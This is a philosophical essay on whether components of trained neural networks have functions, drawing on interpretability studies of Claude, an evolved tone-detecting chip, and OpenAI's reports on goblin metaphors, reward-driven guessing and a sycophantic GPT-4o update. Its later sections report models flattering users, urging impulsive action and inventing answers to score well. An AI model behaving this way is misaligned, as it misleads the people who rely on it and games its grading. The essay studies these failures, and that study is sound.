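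A network that had merely memorised the right output for each of the 16 possible inputs would also agree with the algorithm without interventions, but it might have no components that pass the patching test. Causal abstraction therefore gives a fairly precise meaning to Cummins's requirement that an analysis be adequate, since the analysis must predict what happens under interventions as well as the ordinary outputs.

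More than one analysis may pass this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which one unit compares the first two inputs, another computes the final answer from all four, and the output copies that answer. No unit in this circuit separately computes whether the last two inputs match. Yet every state of the second circuit translates into exactly one state of the first, because the final answer and whether the first two inputs match together determine whether the last two match. A simple change to one circuit may correspond to a complicated combination of changes to the other, so which description fits depends partly on which changes we count as single interventions.

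Researchers face similar choices with large models, since the same method can divide a model into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings they use. Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume that one of these divisions must be the true one. They suggest judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, and point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real. Cummins could easily accept this because he already treats functions as relative to an analysis, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants to know what a feature is really for.

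### How Claude declines to answer

Claude can say which sport Michael Jordan plays. It could also name a sport when asked about someone it has no information on, since a sport is a likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit that makes such guesses less likely.

In a conversation between a user and an assistant, features that respond to the assistant's role activate features that represent being unable to answer the question, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for names in general also activate features for an unknown name by default. If the name is familiar, features for that particular person inhibit the "can't answer" features and activate others that represent knowing the answer. The rest of the network can then supply the answer. For Jordan, some features specifically promoted "basketball", while the word "sport" in the question promoted the names of sports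 in general.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing how active the "known answer" and "can't answer" features were in Claude itself. They could make it invent an answer when it didn't know one, or withhold an answer it knew. Changing the behaviour in both directions is better evidence than a single ablation, which might have made Claude worse at answering just by damaging it.

In Cummins's terms, the capacity under analysis is Claude's ability to answer questions about people it has information on and decline the rest. The features for a familiar person have the function of inhibiting the "can't answer" features, because this inhibition helps explain how Claude does it. Claude acquired this arrangement in training, and nobody at Anthropic wrote it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even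 the successful analyses cover a small part of what goes on in the model.

The same circuit seems to cause some made-up answers that no researcher provoked. In one case, Claude made a mistake when asked for a paper by a particular author. There is some evidence that it recognised the name and so wrongly treated the question as one it could answer. Lindsey and colleagues call these "misfires" of the circuit, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* likewise describes a mechanism that misfires when the model recognises someone but lacks the specific knowledge.

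Causal role alone doesn't justify calling this a misfire. On the researchers' account, the author's name was familiar, and familiarity overrode the default just as it did for Jordan, so no part stopped working. Whether the features for that name performed their function depends on which of Claude's abilities we are analysing. They didn't help it decline a question it couldn't answer, but they played their usual role in its ability to answer confidently about well-known people.

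The lawyer who filed invented cases would be sure which of these abilities matters, because he thinks a chatbot is for answering questions, but that is a claim about its deployment function. Someone else might appeal to selected functions, arguing that if training rewarded correct answers and penalised invented ones, perhaps it favoured these features because familiarity with a name usually went with knowing about the person, much as small dark things were usually flies. Either way, the standard by which we judge that the circuit misfired comes from outside the causal-role analysis.

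### Making a difference and having a role

Even when misfiring isn't in question, a successful intervention isn't enough to establish what a component does. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable doesn't decode the signal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component is causally relevant to a behaviour and showing which role it has. They also warn against assuming, before any intervention, that a network uses the information researchers can read from its activations. Language models, for instance, can encode grammatical properties that the task they learned doesn't require.

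Neuroscientists distinguish between the effect of disrupting a part of the brain and what that part itself contributes. If researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing upsets other circuits that depend on the region, so researchers who saw only the first result would overestimate what the region itself contributes. Artificial neural networks can also compensate for damage. When some attention heads are ablated, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input.

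A small effect from ablating a component therefore doesn't show that the component has no function. Cummins made nearly the same point about kidneys, arguing against Ernest Nagel's view that a part's function is something the system couldn't do without the part. Each kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although someone with a healthy right kidney could manage without the left. A researcher who treats ablation as a test of whether a component has any function risks repeating Nagel's mistake.

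Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and deriving predictions that rival accounts wouldn't share, such as where and when an effect should appear. Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyme is a good example. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". Changing the features at other points didn't affect the rhyme. If the features just made their words more likely wherever they occurred, those changes should also have had an effect. This supports the claim that the features' role is to choose an ending in advance, at least in the roughly half of poems where the researchers found such features.

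According to Hu and colleagues, the results of activation patching can vary with how researchers alter the input and score the output. Two groups could patch the same component and disagree about its importance without either making an error, because they measured its contribution to slightly different things.

### Dirt in a pipe

A standard objection to Cummins's definition is that it counts too many things as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so on this definition it seems to have a function. The heart's thumping raises the same problem, since it contributes to the noise the body makes.

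Cummins discussed a version of the second case. Every part of the circulatory system makes some sound, the sounds combine into a general noise, and the heart is responsible for the throbbing. He accepted this but didn't think it was much of an analysis. In his view, talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that a complicated organisation is needed to get from one to the other. The heart's noise is much like the noise it helps to explain. Similarly, the dirt blocks liquid, which is most of what there was to explain about the pipe.

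Cummins admitted that this makes function a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary, and that philosophers may find this disappointing. Some philosophers want a stricter rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Paul Davies's proposal to ascribe functions only to parts of hierarchically organised systems.

Neural networks meet Cummins's standards well. Their basic operations are little more than multiplying, adding and comparing with zero, which are far simpler than writing a couplet, and the way these operations are organised is enormously complicated. His reply therefore excludes very little inside a network. It may exclude a feature that only makes numbers more likely after an arithmetic question. Lindsey and colleagues call such parts "boring" because they are essential to the answer but don't explain why the model gives one number rather than another.

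Cummins's account allows interesting analyses of unwelcome capacities. A researcher might analyse Claude's capacity to invent papers by real authors, and in that analysis the features for familiar names have the function of allowing the inventions. Cummins was joking at another theory's expense when he remarked that the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis, but a safety researcher could seriously want an analysis of this kind. Such an analysis is fine as long as nobody infers that the features are *for* producing inventions, in the way that a corkscrew is for pulling corks.

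Millikan thinks her notion of proper function and Cummins's notion of function are both useful in biology, and has said that Cummins's aim was entirely different from hers. On this view, the dirt in the pipe is a counterexample only if Cummins was trying to say what things are for.

### Broken parts and normal ones

The other standard objection is about malfunction. By the first clause of the definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a stopped heart does not have the function of pumping blood. Wright's formula has the same problem.

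A common reply, which Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1993 and Cummins later adopted, distinguishes a type of part from its individual members. Hearts as a type have the function of pumping because their pumping helps explain circulation. An individual heart malfunctions if it can't pump as other hearts do.

In *What Are Neural Representations?*, Hacohen (2022) applies this idea to certain nerve cells that run from the inner ear to the brain. Their firing rate tracks how fast the head is turning, which helps the eyes stay fixed on an object. If one person's cells don't track the head's speed, those cells are malfunctioning relative to the explanation of how people keep their gaze steady.

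Garson objects that somebody still has to decide what the type's function is. If the function is whatever most members do, malfunctioning is just being unusual. If it depends on our interests, a part malfunctions whenever it can't do what we want. Garson would like his hands to have retractable metal claws, but their absence isn't a dysfunction. Hacohen replies that an adequate explanation determines the function, rather than what most members do or what we want, and no adequate explanation of anything people can do mentions claws. He accepts that on his account there are no functions without explanatory aims.

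The distinction between types and members is harder to apply to a network. Copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku on different servers share the same weights, so the circuit that let through an invented paper in one copy would do much the same in another. A copy with a corrupted file might malfunction by comparison with the rest, but that isn't what happened here. We could instead treat each occasion on which the features activate as a separate member of the type. If Claude usually knows about the people whose names it recognises, the invented paper is an exception. But then we are counting cases again, which Garson objected to.

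Hacohen would say that the function depends on the explanation being given. He notes that the nerve cells' firing correlates with fluid movement in the inner ear as well as with head turning, and that the cells count as tracking the head only because the explanation of steady gaze describes them that way. Claude's features could likewise be described as tracking which names are familiar or which people Claude has information about. They were right about the author on the first description but misfired on the second. If both descriptions adequately explain Claude's usual behaviour, then on Hacohen's account whether the features misfired depends on which explanation is used.

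Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that explanations of how bodies and brains work rely partly on a notion of normal function, which we also use when we say that a part is working properly or is impaired. She argues that Cummins's original definition doesn't capture this notion. For example, a textbook describes a healthy heart, but real hearts vary and some have leaking valves. An author who leaves those out is already relying on some idea of how hearts are supposed to work. Neander thinks normal functions can play this role in an explanation even if they are selected functions, which do nothing to make a heart beat now.

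If she is right, causal-role analysis of the heart depends on the other theories. The argument is weaker for a single network. A researcher doesn't need to idealise from a varied population of Claudes, because the weights of one copy can be written down exactly, including whatever leads to its mistakes. When someone compares a model before and after an ablation, the "normal" model is the unaltered one.

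The choice of what to explain can still depend on an idea of how the system should work. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the Dallas prompt as one that Claude completes successfully, and looked for the steps that led to the right answer. If Claude had said "Houston", they would probably have looked for what went wrong, even though Claude would have computed that answer with the same kinds of multiplication and addition.

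## Whether parts that no engineer designed can have functions

Features for a familiar name seem to have let Claude cite a paper that didn't exist. To call that a misfire, we need a standard for what the features are supposed to do. For an ordinary part, the designer usually sets that standard. A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty is broken, because somebody put it there to show how much fuel is left. But Claude's name features formed in training. Nobody at Anthropic put them there, and researchers had to look for them.

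Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, observes that engineers assume the artefacts they make, and all the components, have technical functions. This assumption is fairly safe for a car, since somebody designed nearly every part, but it is the point in dispute for a trained network.

### What engineers would have to believe

In 2024 the philosopher C. Hurshman published *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, about networks whose inner workings their own engineers don't understand. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference paper from 2026, Hurshman argues that the components of such networks have no functions that derive from intentions. As the conference paper reports it, the argument is roughly this:

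1. A component has a function derived from engineers' intentions only if the engineers have the necessary beliefs about how it works.
2. The engineers of an opaque network don't have those beliefs.
3. So the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from engineers' intentions.

The first premise is plausible because intending a thing for a purpose seems to require thinking about it. A cook can't intend the third shelf of a cupboard to hold the flour without knowing that there is a third shelf. ICE theorists also require people who ascribe a function to a thing to have justified beliefs about what it can do.

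The second premise is about what engineers know. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a reading of machine learning through the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, remarks that nobody can point to the line of code that specifies how a model understands faces. It cites Chris Olah and colleagues, who observed in 2020 that features in deep networks are discovered in training rather than designed. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) goes further, claiming that we can't know which algorithm a deep network implements because the network develops it by itself during training.

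That last step is hasty, because people can work out what a part does even if nobody designed it, as Harvey did with the heart. Researchers have since identified parts of the algorithms inside some networks, including the circuit that makes Claude decline to answer, so engineers' ignorance is partial and may shrink. Hurshman's premise is easier to defend if it is read as a claim about the time of training, when the people who chose the data and the objective had no beliefs about the particular features that would result.

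But then it is unclear whether a feature gains a function when somebody finds out what it does. Suppose that on Monday nobody knows what a certain feature does, and on Tuesday a researcher shows that it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If beliefs formed at any time can give a feature a function, this one may acquire its function on Tuesday, and the researcher has helped to create what looked like a discovery. If only beliefs that guided the making of the network count, the researcher's belief came too late. The developer could still freeze the feature's weights on Wednesday so that it survives into the next version, and then somebody would have selected it for what it does, even though its behaviour hadn't changed since Monday.

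Kroes distinguishes ascribing a function from assigning one. To *ascribe* a function is to express a belief, such as "This thing is for driving screws", which may be true or false. To *assign* a function is a performative act, as when someone picks up a stone and makes it the doorstop. Hurshman's argument gives good reason to think that nobody assigned functions to the components of an opaque network. Researchers can still ascribe functions to them, and some of those ascriptions will be true if anything other than an assignment can give a component a function.

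The argument also does not show that these components have no functions of any kind. That conclusion would require the further premise that intentions are the only source of functions, which anyone who accepts selected functions or causal-role functions will reject.

### Roman concrete and a dropped screw

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the first premise and argues that intentions can give functions to components indirectly. A component has the function of doing F if its doing F contributes to the whole system's deployment function. Nobody needs to know that the component exists. This definition is close to Cummins's, except that researchers can't choose which of the system's capacities to analyse, because the people who make and use the system have already settled what it is for.

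The paper's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Its durability depends on certain minerals, which form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of such structures, so they can't have intended them, but they did intend the concrete to survive in the sea, and the plates help it do that. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

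The minerals formed when water reacted with rock, and the Roman builders did not add them. The builders chose the ingredients and left the rest to chemistry, much as developers choose a network's training data and objective and leave the weights to gradient descent.

The example doesn't clearly separate the two accounts, because Roman builders presumably kept using mixtures that had lasted. If so, later batches contained the minerals partly because the same minerals had kept earlier structures standing, and Millikan could say that forming plates was a selected function. To separate the accounts, we would have to ask about the first batch anyone poured into the sea.

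A thought experiment in Philip Kitcher's essay *Function and Design* (1993) avoids this problem. Someone is building a machine for a certain job and hasn't realised that two of its parts need to be connected. A small screw falls in unnoticed, lodges between the parts and connects them, so the machine works. Kitcher says that the screw has the function of making the connection, although the builder has no intentions about the screw, and nobody selected it or copied it from earlier screws that had fallen into machines. Its function comes from the builder's intention that the machine should do its job, which it can't do without the screw.

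A builder who later opened the machine might say, correctly, that the screw wasn't supposed to be there, but that concerns only how the screw got there. If the builder took it out, the machine would stop, and the sensible fix would be to solder in a wire. The wire would clearly be for connecting the two parts, which is what the screw had been doing.

The example of the dirt that acts as a valve in a pipe leaves out whether anyone wanted the liquid to flow only one way. If someone did and had forgotten to fit a valve, the dirt would be in the same position as the screw. If nobody cared, the dirt would have an effect but no function. Cummins could distinguish the dirt from more interesting parts only by degree, whereas the system's purpose settles whether the dirt has a function.

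### A circuit that evolved on a chip

There is a real example of an artefact whose maker had no idea what its parts would do. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported that he had evolved an electronic circuit to distinguish two tones. He used a chip whose cells could be rewired by software, and he worked with a corner of it, ten cells by ten. The procedure was as follows:

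1. Generate 50 random strings of bits, each of which specifies a wiring of the 100 cells.
2. Load each wiring onto the chip, play it a low tone and a high one, and score it by how much its average output differs between them.
3. Make a new set of 50 strings from the old one, with more copies of the high scorers, and with some mixing and random changes.
4. Repeat.

After several thousand rounds, the chip gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally have included a clock to time the incoming waves, but this circuit had none. Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant, much the same test as ablation. Many cells made no difference, but a few mattered even though no wire led from them to the output. These presumably worked through some physical side effect, perhaps through the power supply.

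Thompson wanted a tone detector and had no beliefs about those cells. If Hurshman's first premise is right, the cells have no function that derives from Thompson's intentions. On the deployment account they do have one, because they help the circuit tell the tones apart, which is what Thompson wanted it for. It would be strange for an engineer repairing the chip to treat the cells as irrelevant.

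But Thompson's method also included rivals, copies and inheritance, so a theory of selected functions applies to it more easily than to gradient descent, and the theory gives the same answer. The accounts would disagree if the circuit were given a new use. The circuit worked reliably only within a limited range of temperatures. Suppose a technician notices this and keeps the chip running as a warning that the laboratory is too hot. On the deployment account, whatever makes the circuit fail in the heat now has the function of giving the warning. On the selected-functions account, the failure is still a by-product, because Thompson's procedure never selected circuits for failing in the heat.

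### An error and the part responsible for it

According to the conference paper, deployment functions have two advantages over Cummins's functions. First, they allow for malfunction. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. On Cummins's account, the component is only playing a different causal role. Second, deployment functions allow for misrepresentation. If a component's deployment function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.

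Claude's name features fit this description. Claude is for answering questions, among other things, and the features normally contribute by indicating that it has information about the person. In the case of the invented paper, Claude apparently had no information about what the author had written. So something went wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on what training favoured.

The definition needs the word "characteristic" because a part contributes nothing on the occasions when it fails. Without that word, a component would lose its function whenever it failed, which is also the problem with Wright's and Cummins's definitions. The word requires a component to have a record of mostly succeeding, or at least a disposition to succeed. If faces carry no information about lying, then nothing inside the network meant to detect lies from people's faces can contribute to detecting them. The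 system would still have a deployment function, because people use it to detect lies, but its components would have no functions and so could not malfunction.

Even when a system often succeeds, a standard for the whole system doesn't determine which part is at fault when it fails. The name features contribute to Claude's answers both by responding to familiar names and by tracking whom Claude has information about, so both are functions under the definition. When Claude was given the author's name, the features responded to its familiarity but failed to track whether Claude had information about the author. A researcher could attribute the wrong answer to a malfunction in the features, or could say that they worked properly in a circuit that relies too much on familiarity.

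*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) says that to assess whether a deep network fulfils its teleological function (what it is for), we have to decompose it into components and understand what they contribute. This seems too strong as a general claim. A bank can check whether SmartCredit picks out bad risks by waiting to see who repays, without examining the network's components. The bank needs to decompose the network when it wants to know why the scores are wrong, or whether they will be wrong for new kinds of applicants.

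### Present use and past training

The conference paper grants that selected functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. It argues for preferring deployment functions because researchers who study the insides of networks want explanations that help them predict how a model will fail, reduce bad behaviour, and build models that serve us better. These aims mostly concern the tasks that people use a model for now, so if training stabilised a component for some other reason, that reason matters less.

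The story of the tank network illustrates the difference. Training favours a component that responds to clouds because it separates the training photographs correctly. An army deciding whether to trust the network needs to know that this component doesn't help it recognise tanks on an ordinary day. On the deployment account, the component has no function in the army's network, which seems more useful to report.

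History still matters as evidence. Someone who knows that the greenhouse and the shed were always at the same temperature in the training data can predict the model's failure without examining its weights. This is compatible with the conference paper's view, because what we need to know to discover a function may differ from what makes it a function.

Deployment functions suit other research aims less well. A safety researcher may want to know which components would help a model conceal something from its users. People don't deploy the model for concealment, so helping with it doesn't give a component a deployment function, however important the component is. The researcher needs causal roles instead. The argument from researchers' aims therefore supports deployment functions for some kinds of research, but doesn't show that components have no other functions.

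Cojocariu has another reason to doubt that training history is the right source. He argues that theories of meaning based on selection became credible as accounts of animals that can't speak, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. In his view, these theories lose their explanatory force when philosophers apply them to systems that training has selected for producing adequate language. Deployment functions would avoid this objection because they don't depend on what training selected for. They still wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, because he thinks contact with the world is an achievement of organisms, to which things matter, and using a network for a purpose doesn't make anything matter to the network.

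### When the customer changes

If a component's function depends on what people use the system for, that function should change when they use the system for something else. The greenhouse model, for example, outputs half the greenhouse temperature plus half the shed temperature. Suppose the makers sell a copy to a neighbour who grows mushrooms in the shed and wants to know its temperature.

On days when the two buildings are equally warm, both customers get the right answer. When the greenhouse is at 2 degrees and the shed is at 0, both copies output 1. For the owner of the greenhouse, this is 1 degree too low, and the error comes from the second weight, which normally supplies the other half of the greenhouse temperature but here supplies 0 instead of 1. For the neighbour, it is 1 degree too high, and the error comes from the first weight, which supplies 1 instead of 0. Although the two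 copies are identical, the weight that stands in for missing information in one carries the right information in the other.

This view is easier to accept for someone who agrees with Dennett that the vending machine came to detect quarter-balboas when it moved to Panama. But the view implies that nobody can determine a component's deployment function from the weights alone.

The consequence is harder to accept when functions are supposed to determine what a model's internal states represent, as they are in the conference paper. If a customer asks Claude factual questions, its features for Texas contribute by carrying information about which state a city is in. If a linguist uses the same model only to measure how predictable certain words are, the features contribute by carrying information about which words tend to occur together. So the same activation seems to represent a state for one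 customer and facts about words for the other. This is odd if representations are meant to explain how the model computes "Austin", since the computation is the same in both cases. A defender could reply that the explanation concerns success at a task, and that the two customers have set different tasks.

Large models also serve many customers at once, so an insurer's chatbot and a ghost-story writer may run on the same weights. The "can't answer" features help the chatbot but may hinder the story writer. Their function has to be relative to a use, just as the function of a worker on an assembly line that makes two products is relative to the product.

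It is harder to say whose use counts. The definition requires only that agents design, deploy *or* use the system to do something, so it covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank. The features that make the letters sound official would then have the function of deceiving people. Restricting the definition to established uses, as ICE theorists do when they ask for a plan that people pass on to others, would not exclude fraudsters who pass on their plans. It may be better to let the fraudster's use count and to remember that "supposed to" then means only "needed for the fraudster's plan", which gives no one else a reason to want the features to work.

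### Models that nobody uses

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model but cancels the product before release. The model still has a deployment function, because a system's deployment function can come from what people designed it to do as well as from what they use it for. Its components will never contribute to answering a customer, so "contributes" has to mean something like "would contribute if people used the system as planned", which seems a harmless change.

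Models built only for research are a stranger case. Chen and colleagues trained their language models because they wanted to learn how grammatical attention forms, and nobody needed the missing words that the models filled in. If these models are for studying training, a useless attention head might contribute to that purpose as much as a useful one, provided researchers learn something from it. The natural reply is that Chen and colleagues also designed the models to fill in missing words, as a way to study them, and that the heads have their functions relative to that more modest purpose.

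In a harder case, a model is trained without anyone intending it. A typing error starts a training job, which runs for weeks on data and feedback that another team had assembled. No one knows that the resulting model exists, but by coincidence it has the same weights as a chatbot that an insurer uses. On the deployment account, the stray model's components have no functions. On the selected-effects account, they have whatever functions the stray model's own training gave them. On Cummins's account, they have the same causal roles as the components of the insurer's chatbot, relative to the same analysis.

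The deployment account seems right about what the stray model is supposed to do. It isn't supposed to advise on claims, because nobody has given it that job. But the conference paper also uses deployment functions to determine what a model's features represent. On that view, the twin's features would represent Texas while the stray model's would represent nothing, even though both models would answer "Austin" and compute it in the same way. The stray model's features would start to represent Texas once an employee found the file and began asking it questions.

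The definition says that a component has a function *if* it contributes to what people use the system for. That leaves room for functions from other sources, so the definition doesn't force this result. In that form it answers Hurshman, because it shows how intentions can give functions to parts that nobody has beliefs about. But it doesn't establish the designer requirement, which says that a component has a function *only if* designers intended it, directly or by derivation. It even conflicts with the requirement in one respect, since the neighbour with the mushrooms can give the weights new functions without being a designer in any ordinary sense.

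### Three places to look for a purpose

If components get their functions from the purpose of the whole system, it matters where that purpose comes from. Cappelen and Dever consider three possible sources: the system's designers, the system's own persistence, and the larger whole that people and AI systems form together. Deployment functions fit the first source if it includes users and deployers as well as designers. The other two would make functions less dependent on anyone's intentions.

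The parts of an organism can get their functions from helping to keep it alive. A neural network does little to keep itself in existence, because its weights are a file that people store and back up. It may still persist because of what it does for those people, which is roughly how Rahwan and colleagues understand the function of a machine's behaviour. But a chatbot that makes money will last longer than one that doesn't. By this standard, a component that brought in money by keeping customers talking would be performing its function, whether or not it helped to answer their questions.

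*Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different way for a system to supply its own standard. Some artefacts contain mechanisms that compensate for disturbances, and we can understand these mechanisms as keeping the artefact directed at the same thing. What they keep stable then defines what counts as the artefact being broken or fooled. A clock that corrects itself by a radio signal is wrong when it drifts from the signal, which we could tell from the mechanism without asking the clockmaker. The essay adds that explicit intention isn't necessary, because many evolved artefacts maintain themselves in this way although they have no explicit designers.

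When researchers remove attention heads from a trained network, later components can partly compensate for the loss. But they restore whatever the network would have computed with those heads intact, which could include an invented citation. This compensation therefore gives us a standard for whether a network has changed, but not for whether it is right.

On the third candidate view, a component's function is what it contributes to a larger whole that the network belongs to. SmartCredit is part of a bank, which has to lend money to people who will mostly repay it, and SmartCredit's neurons help the bank do that by contributing to the scores. A component can therefore have a function even if nobody thought about it and the system doesn't preserve itself. The view also implies that the stray model's components have no functions, because the stray model isn't part of any larger whole.

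However, a bank does many things. Its staff may find that complaints end sooner when they can say that the algorithm refused the loan. SmartCredit would then help protect them from argument, perhaps without anyone having intended it. Whether this is a function or a by-product depends on what the bank is for, so the bank needs a purpose, which might come from its founders, its customers, the law or the history of banking. Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, remarks that it is difficult to show that an artefact's function requires the intentions of any particular agent, though there would be no artefacts without human designers, makers and users in general. If a neuron in SmartCredit has a function because of the bank's purposes, there may be no one person whose intention gave it that function.

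## Behaviour that the makers did not intend

When a system does what its makers intended, and does it because training rewarded it, all accounts of function lead to much the same conclusion. Unintended behaviour is a better test of these accounts, because the behaviour that training favours is not always what the makers intended.

Training favours a behaviour if updates made it more likely *because* it lowered the loss or raised the reward. A behaviour is a by-product if it became more likely because it accompanied another behaviour that training favoured. Only behaviour that training favoured is a candidate for a selected function. The cases in this section can be roughly classified as follows, though several are hard to assign to a single category.

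| | Training favoured it | Training did not favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The makers intended it** | A playful style in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality | Keeping a safeguard through later fine-tuning |
| **The makers did not intend it** | Guessing, flattery, goblins in the Nerdy personality, and perhaps attacks on a scorer | Goblins in other conversations, malice after training on insecure code, and errors on doctored images |

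### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained it with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than outputs for the same tasks that did not.

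OpenAI deliberately rewarded playfulness in the Nerdy personality, and unknowingly rewarded goblin metaphors too. On the selected-effects account, the metaphors therefore have a function, which is whatever effect earned them higher scores. They might have scored well because they made the writing more playful, or because the scorer happened to favour mentions of creatures. If playfulness was the reason, the metaphors served OpenAI's purpose in a way that OpenAI hadn't thought of. The comparison of scores doesn't show which explanation is correct.

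Goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy personality, where they couldn't earn this reward. OpenAI tracked both kinds of conversation during training and found that mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in each. The goblins outside Nerdy therefore seem to have begun as by-products. OpenAI later used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model that learns from such examples lowers its loss by writing "goblin" where they do. Training had thus come to favour the behaviour directly, and the behaviour passed from one model to the next by copying, much as Millikan's theory requires.

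On the deployment account, the goblins are mostly an accident. OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so it is hard to say that an answer containing one has failed at anything. The explanation of the habit relies on reward scores and word counts, and it would be the same if OpenAI had wanted the goblins. OpenAI's intentions did help the investigators, though, because they knew which part of the system OpenAI had optimised for playfulness and could look there.

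### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers about people's birthdays partly to pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out from other facts. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. This gives a rough lower limit for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no such errors,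 but it would be very bad at predicting text. At this stage, false birthdays are a by-product of fitting the text well, and they would occur even if every sentence in it were true.

Later training could remove these false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded works against this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses will score about ten points, and a model that answers "I don't know" will score none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't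 know" and the other gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

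OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the incentive to guess but doesn't prove that it caused the errors.

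A benchmark doesn't change any weights, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But evaluations could cause them indirectly, because developers may use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training, or may try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results. Selecting among whole models in this way is more like natural selection than gradient descent is.

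The grading favours a habit of guessing because some guesses are right. A false birthday earns no more than "I don't know", so it doesn't follow that training selected for false answers. A habit can have a function that it usually fails to perform, just as a mating display can have the function of attracting a mate even if it rarely does. So even on the selected-effects account, the function of guessing is to produce right answers, and a false birthday is a failure to perform it.

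The deployment account also counts the false birthday as a failure if people use the chatbot to answer questions, but the two accounts disagree about what the model should have done. Under the grading that shaped it, the model was right to guess and was unlucky. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, so the model should not have guessed. The "can't answer" features in Claude suggest that a network can learn to admit uncertainty.

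Kalai and colleagues can explain the chatbot's guessing without mentioning what anyone wanted it to do. They also define errors mostly without reference to intentions, by whether a statement is true. The exception is when a user asks for fiction, so whether a falsehood counts as an error depends partly on the user's purpose.

### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

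OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the goblin case.

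If this is right, flattery has a selected function, since updates made it more likely because it won approval. The two temperatures in the greenhouse model always coincide, but helpful answers and agreeable answers sometimes differ, and where they do, users could reward the agreeable one. To that extent, the training history unambiguously favoured agreeing with people.

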